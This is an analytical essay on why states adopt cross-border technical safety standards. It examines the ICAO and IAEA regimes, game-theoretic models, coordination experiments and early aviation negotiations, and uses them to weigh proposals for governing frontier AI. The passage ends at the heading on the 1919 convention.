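# Cross-border harm and mutual dependence as reasons for states to accept technical safety standards, from aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI

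## The aviation and nuclear safety regimes, and the claim about why states joined them

States have agreed on common technical safety rules for several dangerous technologies, including aircraft and nuclear reactors, which writers on artificial intelligence often cite. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations body, sets standards for international civil aviation under the 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, known as the Chicago Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, publishes standards for preventing nuclear accidents. Neither body can ground an airline or close an unsafe reactor, but governments use both sets of standards. A common explanation is that the dangers cross borders.

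The strongest version of the explanation is that no state can make its own people safe from these technologies by acting alone. Its citizens fly on aircraft that foreign mechanics maintain and foreign controllers guide, and wind can carry fallout from a reactor accident across borders. On this view, each state gains more from its neighbours' care than it loses by taking care itself, so common standards serve every government's self-interest and need little policing. If that is right, any technology with cross-border dangers should attract similar agreement. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz come close to this view in their chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies, where they write that ICAO's members all have "a vested interest in global aviation safety and the relatively free movement of aircraft".

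But the explanation combines two different interests, safety and free movement. Mutual dependence, in which each state's safety or benefits depend on what other states do, can mean at least three things here: exposure to harm from abroad, a need for access to other states' airspace and markets, and a reputation that an industry shares across borders.

A government that fears harm from abroad has a reason to want safety rules for its neighbours, but it has no reason to accept those rules itself unless its neighbours will only accept them if it does too. States can also protect themselves without an agreement more easily in aviation than in nuclear power. Under the Chicago Convention, every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, and no scheduled international service may enter without its permission. A government that distrusts a foreign fleet can keep it out,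 although it cannot protect citizens who board that fleet elsewhere. It cannot keep out fallout from a foreign nuclear accident. If fear of foreign accidents were the main motive, one would expect nuclear power to have the stricter regime, but aviation does.

The wish for access gives a state a more direct reason to adopt the standard. An airline cannot earn money from a foreign route until a foreign government lets it land. Article 33 of the convention obliges states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, provided that the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. A state that falls below the minimum loses that guarantee, so it has a reason to comply even if it does not fear foreign accidents. This motive is much weaker in nuclear safety, because a reactor stays in one country and needs no foreign permission to run.

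An accident in one country can damage an industry's reputation in others, even if no wreckage or radiation reaches them. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently shut eight of its seventeen reactors, thousands of kilometres from any dangerous fallout. The interest in preventing this kind of damage belongs mainly to states that have an industry to lose. A country without reactors may greatly fear its neighbour's plant but not care about public confidence in nuclear power. The desire to protect an industry's reputation can also work against safety, because a government can protect that reputation by concealing an accident.

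### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO adopts its technical rules, called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), as annexes to the Chicago Convention. It manages more than 12,000 SARPs, on subjects from pilot licensing and airworthiness to air traffic control and accident investigation. A standard is a rule that ICAO considers necessary for safe or regular flight, and states undertake to conform to it. A recommended practice is one that ICAO considers desirable, and states should try to conform to it.

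A proposal usually starts in the Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states, or in the Assembly of all members. The Council passes it to the Air Navigation Commission, whose nineteen members need suitable qualifications and experience, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. States nominate them and the Council appoints them. One of the commission's expert panels, on a subject such as dangerous goods or remotely piloted aircraft, does the research and writes a draft. The commission reviews it and sends it to states and industry for comment. The commission then refines its recommendation, which includes an impact assessment and an implementation plan, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*.

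The Council needs a two-thirds vote, or 24 votes, to adopt a standard. Member states then have three months to object, and only a majority of them (97 of the current 193) can stop the standard. Otherwise it takes effect about four months after the Council's vote. The whole process typically takes two years.

Silence therefore counts as consent, and a standard can apply to a state that never voted for it. Article 38 allows a state to depart from a standard if it finds full compliance impracticable or thinks a different rule necessary, but the state must immediately notify ICAO of the "difference" between its own practice and the standard. When the Council amends an existing standard, a state that does not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice. The Council then informs every other state. The article does not require a state to get permission for a difference, and it sets no penalty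 for having one.

Other governments impose the consequences of falling short of a standard. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft that did not meet an international airworthiness standard when its home state certified it must carry a full list of the shortfalls with its certificate, and it may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. Heffernan and Schwartz observe that a state that has filed a difference from a standard has a motive to harmonise eventually, since other states may come to withhold approvals from its airlines. A government can keep its own rule, but its airlines may then depend on permission from every country on their routes, so the arrangement relies much more on the desire for access than on fear.

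### How the IAEA makes safety standards, and why safeguards are something else

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers: Safety Fundamentals, which state the objective and principles of protection; Safety Requirements, which set out what operators and regulators must do to meet them; and Safety Guides, which recommend how. Despite the word "must", the standards do not generally bind states.

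*IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (Tonhauser 2009), written by the then head of the agency's nuclear and treaty law section, describes how the agency's safety standards are drafted. Specialist committees for nuclear, radiation, waste and transport safety prepare the texts with the agency's staff and adopt them by consensus. All member states may nominate committee members, at their own expense. The committees work only in English and without lawyers. A commission of 28 people, whom the agency selects for technical competence, oversees the whole set. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, approves the Fundamentals and Requirements, and the Director General issues the Guides. The agency had produced more than 200 standards this way when the paper was written.

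States can choose whether to put the IAEA's safety standards into national law. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, notes that countries use the standards in different ways, and that Britain used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own safety principles. The standards do bind the IAEA in its own operations and in projects it assists. They can also gain legal force through other agreements. For instance, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization base their rules for radioactive cargo on the IAEA's transport regulations.

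So the agency's guidance is much firmer for radioactive material carried by aircraft than for material in a reactor. Its transport committee also had more than 120 members in 2009, compared with about 35 on each of the other committees. This difference may only reflect that far more countries ship and receive radioactive material, for hospitals among other uses, than run reactors. It doesn't necessarily show that states take part where access is at stake.

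States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* describes it as the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. It is an incentive convention that relies on national reports and review by the other parties instead of inspection and penalties.

Safeguards are a separate system for detecting the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 makes them compulsory for its parties without nuclear weapons. Those states declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks the declarations using accounting records, seals, cameras and on-site inspections. The IAEA's Board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than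 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities.

Nuclear safety has nothing like this. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter in Microsoft's collection, points out that none of the changes after Chernobyl and Fukushima included measures as intrusive as on-site inspection. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often confuse nuclear safety with safeguards, the system that involves inspectors and the Security Council. Safeguards inspectors account for nuclear material such as plutonium; they don't check a plant's cooling system. The wide reach of safeguards doesn't support the claim about accidents either, because governments accepted them to reassure one another about bombs and, in the early years, as a condition of receiving nuclear material.

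### Four levels of buy-in

A state can accept a standards regime by joining it, writing its standards into national law, complying with them in practice, and letting outsiders check its compliance. It can do each of these without doing the next, and the aviation and nuclear regimes have different requirements for each.

| Level | ICAO standards | IAEA safety standards |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Ratify or adhere to the Chicago Convention | Accept the IAEA's statute |
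| National law | Expected, unless the state files a difference | At the state's discretion |
| Practice | National authorities enforce; other states may restrict airlines from states that fall short | National regulators enforce; foreign governments have no comparable sanction |
| Outside review | ICAO audits states and publishes the reports; some states run their own checks | Peer review missions make non-binding recommendations |

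Membership is the easiest level to count but the least informative. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), a table dated 24 November, lists 195 states and marks 13 as non-members, leaving 182 members. The newest is Timor-Leste, which has no nuclear power plant. The agency's General Conference approved its application on 14 September, according to *国际原子能机构批准东帝汶入会申请* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 华声在线. The formal requirements are light. Under the agency's statute (IAEA, 2026), a state joins by depositing an instrument of acceptance after the Board has recommended it for membership and the General Conference has approved it. The statute also commits the agency to respect states' sovereign rights. Members can also receive technical help with nuclear methods in fields such as energy planning, so a government may join for reasons unrelated to a neighbour's reactor.

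In aviation, too, a state can join without complying. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico did not meet ICAO standards. It barred Mexican airlines from adding services to the United States until September 2023, but Mexico remained an ICAO member throughout.

Tonhauser argued that non-binding instruments sometimes do better than treaties, citing a 2003 code of conduct on radioactive sources that 94 states had promised to implement. Only ten states joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety over the same period. But that convention had been open since 1994, so the ten exclude all the states that had already joined. Making a political promise is also easier than ratifying a treaty. The comparison shows that states readily sign soft commitments, but not whether they secure their radioactive sources.

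### Why frontier AI came into the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write, program and reason across many subjects, whereas older software served a single task. A system at the frontier when an ICAO-style panel began drafting a standard might well be ordinary by the time the Council voted two years later.

The case for borrowing from aviation and nuclear power starts with the fact that AI crosses borders. Microsoft, which sells AI around the world, gives the example of a person in one country using a system developed in another to attack a third. It also wants compatible national rules so that products can move between markets. Heffernan and Schwartz found the same two interests, safety and free movement, in aviation.

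Proposals for governing AI have tended to draw on either the nuclear or the aviation regime. In 2023 OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA for superintelligence, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) instead proposed an international body, modelled on ICAO, that would certify each jurisdiction's AI regulation, possibly with controls on exporting specialised hardware to jurisdictions that lack a certificate. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* justifies that plan partly on the grounds that AI supply chains cross many countries. CIRSD lists several nuclear specialists who have advised against modelling AI governance too closely on their own field.

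### What the evidence can show about motives

Governments rarely record why they accepted a standard, and when they do, they may give the reason that sounds best. Treaty texts have this weakness. For example, the preamble to the Chicago Convention refers to friendship between peoples, safe and orderly development, and equality of opportunity for air services, and almost any motive could have produced that wording. Negotiating records are better evidence, especially where they show what a delegation gave up to get something else. Court rulings and liability treaties are firmer evidence than statements because they show what a government will accept a duty to prevent or pay for.

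Game theory and laboratory experiments can show whether a motive would be strong enough to sustain cooperation if states had it, but not that states did have it. The experiments also study individual people rather than foreign ministries.

Compliance data offer the best chance of telling whether states act to keep market access or out of fear of harm, because a foreign regulator closes its market to particular countries on known dates. If those countries then fix their oversight faster than similar countries under no such pressure, market access was probably the reason. A failure to comply is harder to interpret, since a poor state may want safe aviation but lack the inspectors. It is also hard to interpret the record of a state that has filed no differences from the standards, because it may comply fully or may never have checked.

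When a nuclear safety treaty follows an accident, the timing does not show whether states feared fallout from another accident or feared for the industry's future. Which states pushed for the treaty is better evidence. Neighbouring states without reactors have mainly the fallout to worry about, while governments with large nuclear programmes have both.

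## What game theory and laboratory games predict

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A model with two states and a few numbers is enough to test whether fear of foreign accidents could lead a government to accept a safety standard.

### Two states and one standard

Suppose two identical states each have a dangerous industry. Adopting a safety standard costs a state *c* and removes its risk of an accident. Without the standard, an accident happens with probability *p* and does harm *h* at home and *x* in the other state. A state that adopts the standard spares its own people an expected harm of *ph*, the harm multiplied by its probability. It also spares its neighbour an expected harm of *px*, but gets nothing for doing so.

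A government that considers only its own people will therefore adopt the standard alone if *c* is less than *ph*. If both governments adopt it, each incurs *c* and avoids the harm from both accidents, so both gain if *c* is less than *p*(*h* + *x*).

Let *c* = 10, *p* = 0.1, and *h* = *x* = 60, so that *ph* = 6 and *p*(*h* + *x*) = 12. The table shows one state's expected loss, including what it pays for the standard.

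| | Neighbour adopts | Neighbour does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| State adopts | 10 | 16 |
| State does not adopt | 6 | 12 |

The state loses 4 less by not adopting, whatever the neighbour does. The neighbour faces the same figures, so neither adopts and each loses 12, although each would lose only 10 if both adopted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

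Harm abroad makes each state want the other to be safe, but gives it no self-interested reason to adopt the standard. If *x* rises from 60 to 600, each state's gain from joint adoption rises from 2 to 56, but each still does better if only the other adopts the standard.

A payment from the neighbour could give the state a reason to adopt. The neighbour gains 6 when the state adopts, and the state loses 4 by adopting, so a payment of 5 would leave both better off. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002) gives the example of Finland, which was willing to pay to control pollution in the Russian regions on its border. But payments help only where one state is more exposed than the other. Between identical states the payments cancel out, and the two are left exchanging promises that each has a reason to break.

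Access to foreign markets works differently. Suppose that a state which adopts the standard keeps access worth *m* = 5, and a state which does not adopt loses it. Adoption now brings a state 6 + 5 = 11 for a cost of 10, so it adopts without any payment and without caring what happens abroad. This gives the adoption condition: a state adopts a standard by its own choice when *c* is less than *ph* + *m*. (A fuller version adds to the cost any competitive advantage the state loses by adopting.)

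But someone has to withhold the access, and a state that has not adopted the standard has little reason to shut out others that have not. If only adopters close their markets, a state that expects its neighbour to adopt will adopt too, since it would lose 10 by adopting and 11 by staying out. If it expects its neighbour to stay out, it will also stay out, since it would lose 16 by adopting and 12 by staying out. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what the others do. Universal adoption and universal refusal would both be stable. A state with a large market can move others away from universal refusal by adopting first, if its own gains from the standard cover the cost or if it is willing to take the loss for a while.

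### When a neighbour's carelessness makes care less worthwhile

In this model, the neighbour's carelessness hurts a state but does not change what the state gains from its own precautions. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied situations in which the carelessness of others does change that gain, beginning with airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta and travelled through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the flight. Nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London.

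The same reasoning can apply to two states. Each risks a loss *L* of 100. An unprotected state has a 0.2 probability (*p*) of causing the loss to itself and a 0.3 probability (*q*) of passing a loss on to its neighbour. Protection costs *c* and removes the risk that starts at home, but not the risk from the neighbour.

If the neighbour is protected, a state without protection has an expected loss of *pL*, or 20, so it will pay for protection that costs less than 20. If the neighbour is unprotected, a state that pays for protection still expects to lose 30 to the neighbour's failures. Without protection it expects to lose 44, of which 20 comes from its own failures and 24 from the neighbour's, because the neighbour's failures add a loss only in the 80% of cases where the state has not already suffered one. Protection therefore saves it only 14, which is *pL*(1 − *q*).

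The value of protection falls because a catastrophe can happen only once in the model. A bomb cannot destroy an aircraft that another bomb has already destroyed. In 30% of cases the neighbour's failure would have caused the loss anyway, so the state would have paid for precautions that did not prevent it.

| Cost of protection | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Below 14 | Both invest, whatever each expects of the other |
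| 14 to 20 | Each invests if it expects the other to |
| 20 to 44 | Neither invests, though both would gain if both did |
| Above 44 | Neither invests, and neither would gain from joint investment |

Costs from 14 to 20 create a coordination game, and costs from 20 to 44 create the prisoner's dilemma again. At a cost of 17, two states lose 17 each if both invest and 44 each if both refuse. A state that invests alone loses 47, so two governments that distrust each other can both stay unprotected even though they agree about the danger and want to remove it.

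With more participants, the game has a tipping point: once enough of them invest, the rest want to invest too. Suppose there are ten airlines with the same figures, each spreading its risk of 0.3 evenly over the other nine. If investing costs 17, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that an airline will invest when no more than four of the others are unprotected. Once five airlines have invested, the remaining five will therefore follow without outside pressure. A government or trade association that wants universal protection needs to persuade only enough participants to reach the tipping point.

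The value of taking precautions depends heavily on how the harm spreads. A bomb can go off in only one aircraft, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If each of ten unprotected computers had a 0.3 probability of infecting all the others, protecting only one would be worth less than 1, compared with almost 15 in the airline case. That value falls towards zero as the network grows, so more mutual dependence can mean less reason to be careful.

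Kunreuther and Heal point out that vaccination has the opposite pattern. A person whose neighbours are all vaccinated has little to fear from the disease and so little reason to get vaccinated. States with careful neighbours could be tempted to relax in the same way if most of their risk came from abroad.

Nuclear accidents fit the baggage model poorly. If reactors fail in two neighbouring countries, the second accident does new damage, so a government's precautions keep most of their value even when its neighbour takes none. Reactor safety is therefore closer to the simple model, in which a neighbour's precautions give a state no additional reason to pay for its own. The baggage model fits aviation security better, but baggage screening is only a small part of aviation safety.

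Kunreuther and Heal suggested that protected airlines could refuse passengers and bags from unprotected ones, or that the airlines' trade association could make screening a condition of doing business with its members. In the two-state game, where protection costs 17, a state that expected its neighbour to do nothing would still find protection worthwhile if going without it meant losing access worth a little more than 3. They also considered making each airline liable for the harm it caused to others, but liability requires proof of where the harm began, which took many months of forensic work in the Lockerbie case.

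### Agreements that hold by themselves and agreements that need policing

Agreements need more monitoring and enforcement when states face a prisoner's dilemma than when they face a coordination game. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) divides the problems that lead states to make joint rules into two kinds. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid the same outcome but may disagree about which solution to adopt. They need coordination, such as a convention about which side of the road to drive on, and no state gains by departing from the convention once it is settled. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each state would gain by breaking the rule while others keep it. States then need collaboration, with ways to watch for cheating and ensure compliance.

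Some aviation standards are in each user's own interest to follow, while others can be profitable to break. Pilots and controllers need a common language and common units for altitude. Their governments may disagree about which to choose, but a pilot who uses different units from everyone else is the first to be in danger. Airlines have more reason to break rules on maintenance and crew training, because an airline that skips an inspection saves money at once and will probably have no accident that year. The wide use of standard radio phrases is therefore poor evidence that states will also pay for inspectors.

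Stein called a rule self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it suffers immediately from the breach itself, not from how others respond. By that definition, a standard that states obey to keep access to foreign markets is not self-enforcing, because foreign governments enforce it and must notice the breach and be willing to act.

Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains why agreements on coordination problems tend to last without an outside enforcer. In a coordination game, a state's best choice depends on what the others do, and once the others have chosen well, it has no reason to leave. The better outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, lasts only if it is enforced, and no world authority can force states to keep their treaties.

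The usual answer to this objection is that states that expect to meet again can each threaten to stop cooperating with any state that cheats. Stein doubted that this would help much in international politics, because the stakes are so high that states would defect out of fear of exploitation. His doubt seems too strong for safety standards, because a state whose partners cheat may lose money or suffer an accident but will probably survive. Barrett's doubt is harder to answer. After a breach, the states that kept their promises often do better by renegotiating than by carrying out a punishment that hurts them too, so the threat may not be credible. He finds that full cooperation may be impossible with as few as three states. It is often hardest to achieve when states would gain most from it, because deterring cheating then requires the largest penalties.

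Making trade conditional on membership can help because it gives each state a separate reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, bans trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. Barrett argues that this made joining a coordination game, even though cutting production of the chemicals was still a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restrict trade was credible because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties indicated that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to secure its compliance.

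Tanker safety is closer to aviation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) explain in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that the MARPOL treaty set technical standards for oil tankers to reduce pollution at sea. Coastal states had their own reason to keep substandard tankers out of their ports, and each port that did so made a compliant tanker more valuable to its owner. Coastal states' fear of oil spills thus gave shipowners, and the states where they registered their ships, a commercial reason to accept the standard. For the states of registry, that reason is *m* in the adoption condition.

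That conversion can fail if the excluded states retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg modelled a group of countries that links trade to supplying a public good, a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying. If outsiders can answer tariffs with tariffs, linkage produces at best a coordination game in which failure is one of two stable outcomes. They then tested the game in a laboratory under two voting rules. Under the first, a single vote imposed linkage on the whole group. Under the second, linkage required a majority, which was enough players to reach the tipping point. Players tried linkage more often under the first rule, but they coordinated more successfully and did better overall under the second.

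The result supports treaties that take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications. It applies less clearly to market access in air safety. A government that bars a dangerous airline protects its own passengers and can let safer airlines fly the route, so its threat is easier to believe than the threat of a general tariff, which hurts the country that imposes it. Neighbouring states cannot make a similar threat over a reactor.

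### Which states should push for a standard

The states in the model so far are identical, but real governments differ in how exposed they are to harm and how much a standard would cost them. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) used these two differences to predict negotiating positions. A country that is highly exposed to the damage and can reduce it cheaply should push for strict rules, while one with little exposure and high costs should resist them. They called a country with low exposure and low costs a bystander, and one with high exposure and high costs an intermediate, because it has reasons both to support strict rules and to oppose them.

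Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested this on two treaties, the Montreal Protocol and a European agreement to cut sulphur emissions, which cause acid rain. It largely worked for ozone, where they used skin-cancer rates to gauge exposure, although they conceded that skin cancer has other causes. For acid rain, it correctly identified the countries that pushed for the treaty, but most of the others were passive, whatever their category. In their 2002 review, they also report a test on climate policy by Ian Rowlands, who found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. He sorted countries into three groups, so random guesses would have got about eight right. Exposure and cost seem useful for identifying the leaders but much less so for predicting what other countries will do.

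Costs could also change during the negotiations. Countries accepted stricter ozone rules as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals became cheaper, and countries with clean technology to sell favoured strict rules in both cases. A government that campaigns for a safety standard may similarly want to help its own manufacturers, which already meet the standard while their competitors don't.

In this scheme, a state's exposure includes damage from both its own industry and its neighbours', whereas the adoption condition treats the two separately. The distinction matters for nuclear safety. A country with no reactors that is downwind of another country's has high exposure and would spend almost nothing to meet a strict reactor standard, so it should push hard for one. But its support makes no reactor safer unless the country with the reactors agrees. A count of the states that favour a nuclear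 treaty would include many such countries, and so would overstate how many governments had accepted a costly duty.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta later extended their scheme from negotiation to compliance. They expect exposed signatories with low costs to comply fully or do more than the treaty requires, and signatories with low exposure and high costs to comply little or not at all. They also expect some exposed countries to follow the rules without signing.

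### Why high compliance may show very little

States obey most of their treaties most of the time, though few treaties specify a punishment for breaking them. This may be because states feel bound by their promises or fear for their reputations. Barrett contrasts this explanation with an objection from George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued in 1996 that compliance may be high only because states sign treaties that require little change from what they would have done anyway. Such treaties need hardly any enforcement, but more demanding ones might not survive without it.

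In the two-state model, a standard that costs 5 and saves a state 6 at home will get perfect compliance with or without a treaty, but one that costs 10 for the same benefit will get none without access or a penalty. If negotiators therefore choose the cheaper standard, the treaty will have an excellent compliance record but will have changed nothing. The useful cases for evaluating a safety regime are those in which the standard cost a government more than preventing an accident at home was worth to it.

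If this objection is right, a high compliance rate is evidence of a strong regime only together with evidence of what states would have done without it. The objection does not prove that any particular treaty failed to change what states did. A standard that is cheap to meet may still help if governments had not known about the danger or lacked the technical knowledge to write their own rules. A treaty that requires little at first may also become stricter as costs fall, as happened with ozone.

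Barrett thinks that both sides neglected participation. A state can usually escape a treaty's obligations by leaving it, so a treaty that punishes cheating but not withdrawal cannot really constrain its members. He argues that a treaty that can deter withdrawal can also deter smaller breaches, which need smaller punishments. This works only if others can detect the breaches. Withdrawal is public, but a state that writes a standard into law and then hires no inspectors may escape notice for years. Unless someone checks compliance, a regime could therefore keep all its members and still have little effect on their safety.

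Free riding can also happen inside a treaty that every state has joined. Negotiators who want full membership may agree on a standard so low that no state has much reason to leave, and then every member provides too little. Barrett notes that this can still be better than a strict agreement among a few states, depending on the problem.

### The weakest link in the laboratory

Economists call a benefit a weakest-link good when it depends on the least careful participant. Disease eradication is the standard example, since one country that lets an outbreak continue can put all the others at risk again. The nuclear industry's shared reputation resembles a weakest-link good, but the safety of a particular flight does not, because it depends on one airline and the airports and controllers on its route.

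In theory, identical players should find a weakest-link problem easy to solve. A player who does less than the others lowers the benefit for everyone, including themselves, and one who does more wastes the extra effort. They all prefer that everyone choose the highest level, and each will choose it if they expect the others to.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which students each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each player's payoff depended on their own number and the lowest number in the group. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. A player who chose 1 earned 70 cents whatever the others did.

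In groups of 14 to 16 players, the lowest number soon fell to 1 and stayed there as the game was repeated. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and most settled on 7. Players in the large groups had the same interests as those in the pairs and no temptation to cheat. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what the other players would do.

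A rough calculation shows why group size has such a strong effect. Suppose each of the other players has a 90% chance of choosing 7 and a 10% chance of choosing 1. In a pair, choosing 7 earns $1.18 on average, well above the 70 cents guaranteed by choosing 1. In a group of eight, all seven others choose 7 less than half the time, so the average falls to 67 cents. In a group of fifteen, it is 37 cents. If each of the 192 other states a member of ICAO depends on were 99% reliable, the chance that all of them did their part would still be only about 15%.

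In *The Corona-Pandemic*, Caparrós and Finus (2020) discuss weakest-link games as a model of virus control. They report that later experiments with the same payoffs had similar results. Players' average choices fell below 2 with repetition, and the minimum approached 1. Caparrós and Finus explain this by allowing for small mistakes. A player who thinks others may make mistakes, and that others worry about mistakes too, does best to play safe, and everyone then ends up with the worst stable outcome.

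In other experiments, groups did better after several changes, including financial rewards, lower costs of effort and advice from earlier players. Exclusion is the change most relevant to safety standards. Caparrós and Finus report that groups could reach the best outcome when players could exclude others from the shared benefit. Exclusion protects careful players from careless ones and gives the careless a reason to improve. Governments can exclude foreign airlines, and they can close their borders to travellers in a pandemic, though at great cost. But they cannot stop an accident at a badly run reactor abroad from affecting public opinion of nuclear power.

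Unequal states have another problem, which better communication would not solve. A rich country may want a high level of safety that a poor one finds too expensive. No state can be made to provide more than it would choose for itself, so without help the group gets at most the level that its least willing member prefers. The best level for the group is higher, and reaching it requires transfers from the states that want more safety to those that want less. Paying for inspectors in a poor country may therefore improve safety more than a stricter standard or audit would, since the poor country's difficulty is the cost, *c*.

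### A catastrophe with a known or unknown threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied groups trying to avoid a shared disaster, which is closer to the common explanation for safety regimes than the shared benefit that players built in the weakest-link experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 40 groups of ten.

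Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding, and then made their real contributions. In other versions, after the players had contributed, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20, the threshold between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

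The table gives average group totals in chips.

| Version | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Groups that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a group of ten could reach it if each player gave 15, at a cost of €6 each. A player who expected the other nine to do so could save €6 by giving nothing, but would lose €15. Because every share was needed, the fear of disaster was enough to make players pay, and 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged.

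When the threshold was uncertain, no player's share was decisive any longer. Within the uncertain range, each additional chip raised the chance of escape by one percentage point. That increase was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received a €0.05 return, but the expensive chips that the group needed cost €1 each. Each chip was worth €2 to the ten players together. The group should therefore have bought every chip it could, but no individual had a reason to buy the expensive ones, so the game was again a prisoner's dilemma.

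Players responded by pledging more but contributing less. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged. Questionnaire answers suggest that many used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. In theory, a little uncertainty about the threshold should be harmless too. According to Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, collective action should succeed when this uncertainty is below a certain level and fail above that level.

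There is no known level of care at which aircraft and reactor accidents stop. Each extra inspection or backup pump lowers the odds a little, much like a chip bought in the experiment when the threshold was uncertain. Unlike a chip, an inspection also protects the country that pays for it, and accidents in different countries do not depend on a single total. Even so, the experiment suggests that fear of a shared disaster is not enough to make countries prevent it. Shared fear worked when each player could see that the group would fail without their own contribution.

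Barrett and Dannenberg later tested whether review would help. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes their game, in which players agreed on a common goal and made pledges without knowing exactly how many chips they needed. Letting players review one another's pledges led groups to set higher goals but had little effect on what they gave. This result matters for the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which also relies on peer review. Expert review may still improve safety by finding faults that a government didn't know about, which had no equivalent in the game.

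### From students to states

Students in these experiments risk a few euros for an hour and answer to nobody, whereas a government has ministries, industries and voters that disagree with one another. A government can also spend years preparing its position, and it faces unequal partners who know its history. None of the experiments can show how large *c*, *h* or *m* is for a real state.

Laboratory games are much more reliable for comparing conditions than for predicting how often states will cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg's students all came from the same university and played for the same money, and cooperation collapsed when one feature of the game changed. That feature probably matters to diplomats too. But when pairs of students reach the best outcome, this does not prove that two rival governments would, and the failure of groups of strangers who did not speak is weak evidence about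 ICAO, where states discuss each standard at length.

The students may have faced an easier problem than states in some respects, since they had equal costs, clear rules and honest information about what everyone had contributed. Still, in each of two groups that knew the threshold exactly, one player gave far less than promised and all ten lost their €15. A government that skimps on safety is harder to catch, because it can record inspections it never made and may, by luck, go decades without an accident.

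## The negotiating record of civil aviation

Governments tried to write general rules for international flight in 1910, 1919 and 1944. If fear of foreign accidents led them to negotiate, it should be evident in what they asked for and what they refused to give up.

### Paris, 1910

France called the first diplomatic conference on air navigation because of intrusions, not accidents. According to ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910*, at least ten German balloons allegedly landed in France in 1908, carrying more than 26 aviators, most of them German officers. The French government wanted rules for flights over foreign territory so that such landings would not lead to a confrontation. Nineteen European states met in Paris from 18 May to 29 June 1910. France did not invite states from other continents, since nobody expected their aircraft to reach Europe.

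The delegates made much progress on technical matters. Their draft convention had 55 articles, with chapters on registration, airworthiness certificates, take-off and landing, and annexes on aircraft markings and traffic rules. They could not agree on whether a state had to treat foreign aircraft in its airspace as it treated its own, and no government ratified the draft. ICAO says the legal status of airspace did not cause the failure, but later lists it among the points on which states could not agree. Either way, the states disagreed about access and control. The next year, Britain's Parliament gave the government power to close British airspace to foreign aircraft.

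The harm France feared from foreign aircraft in 1910 was military. A safety standard would not have prevented it, because a balloon carrying German officers could be airworthy.

### The 1919 convention and its rivals

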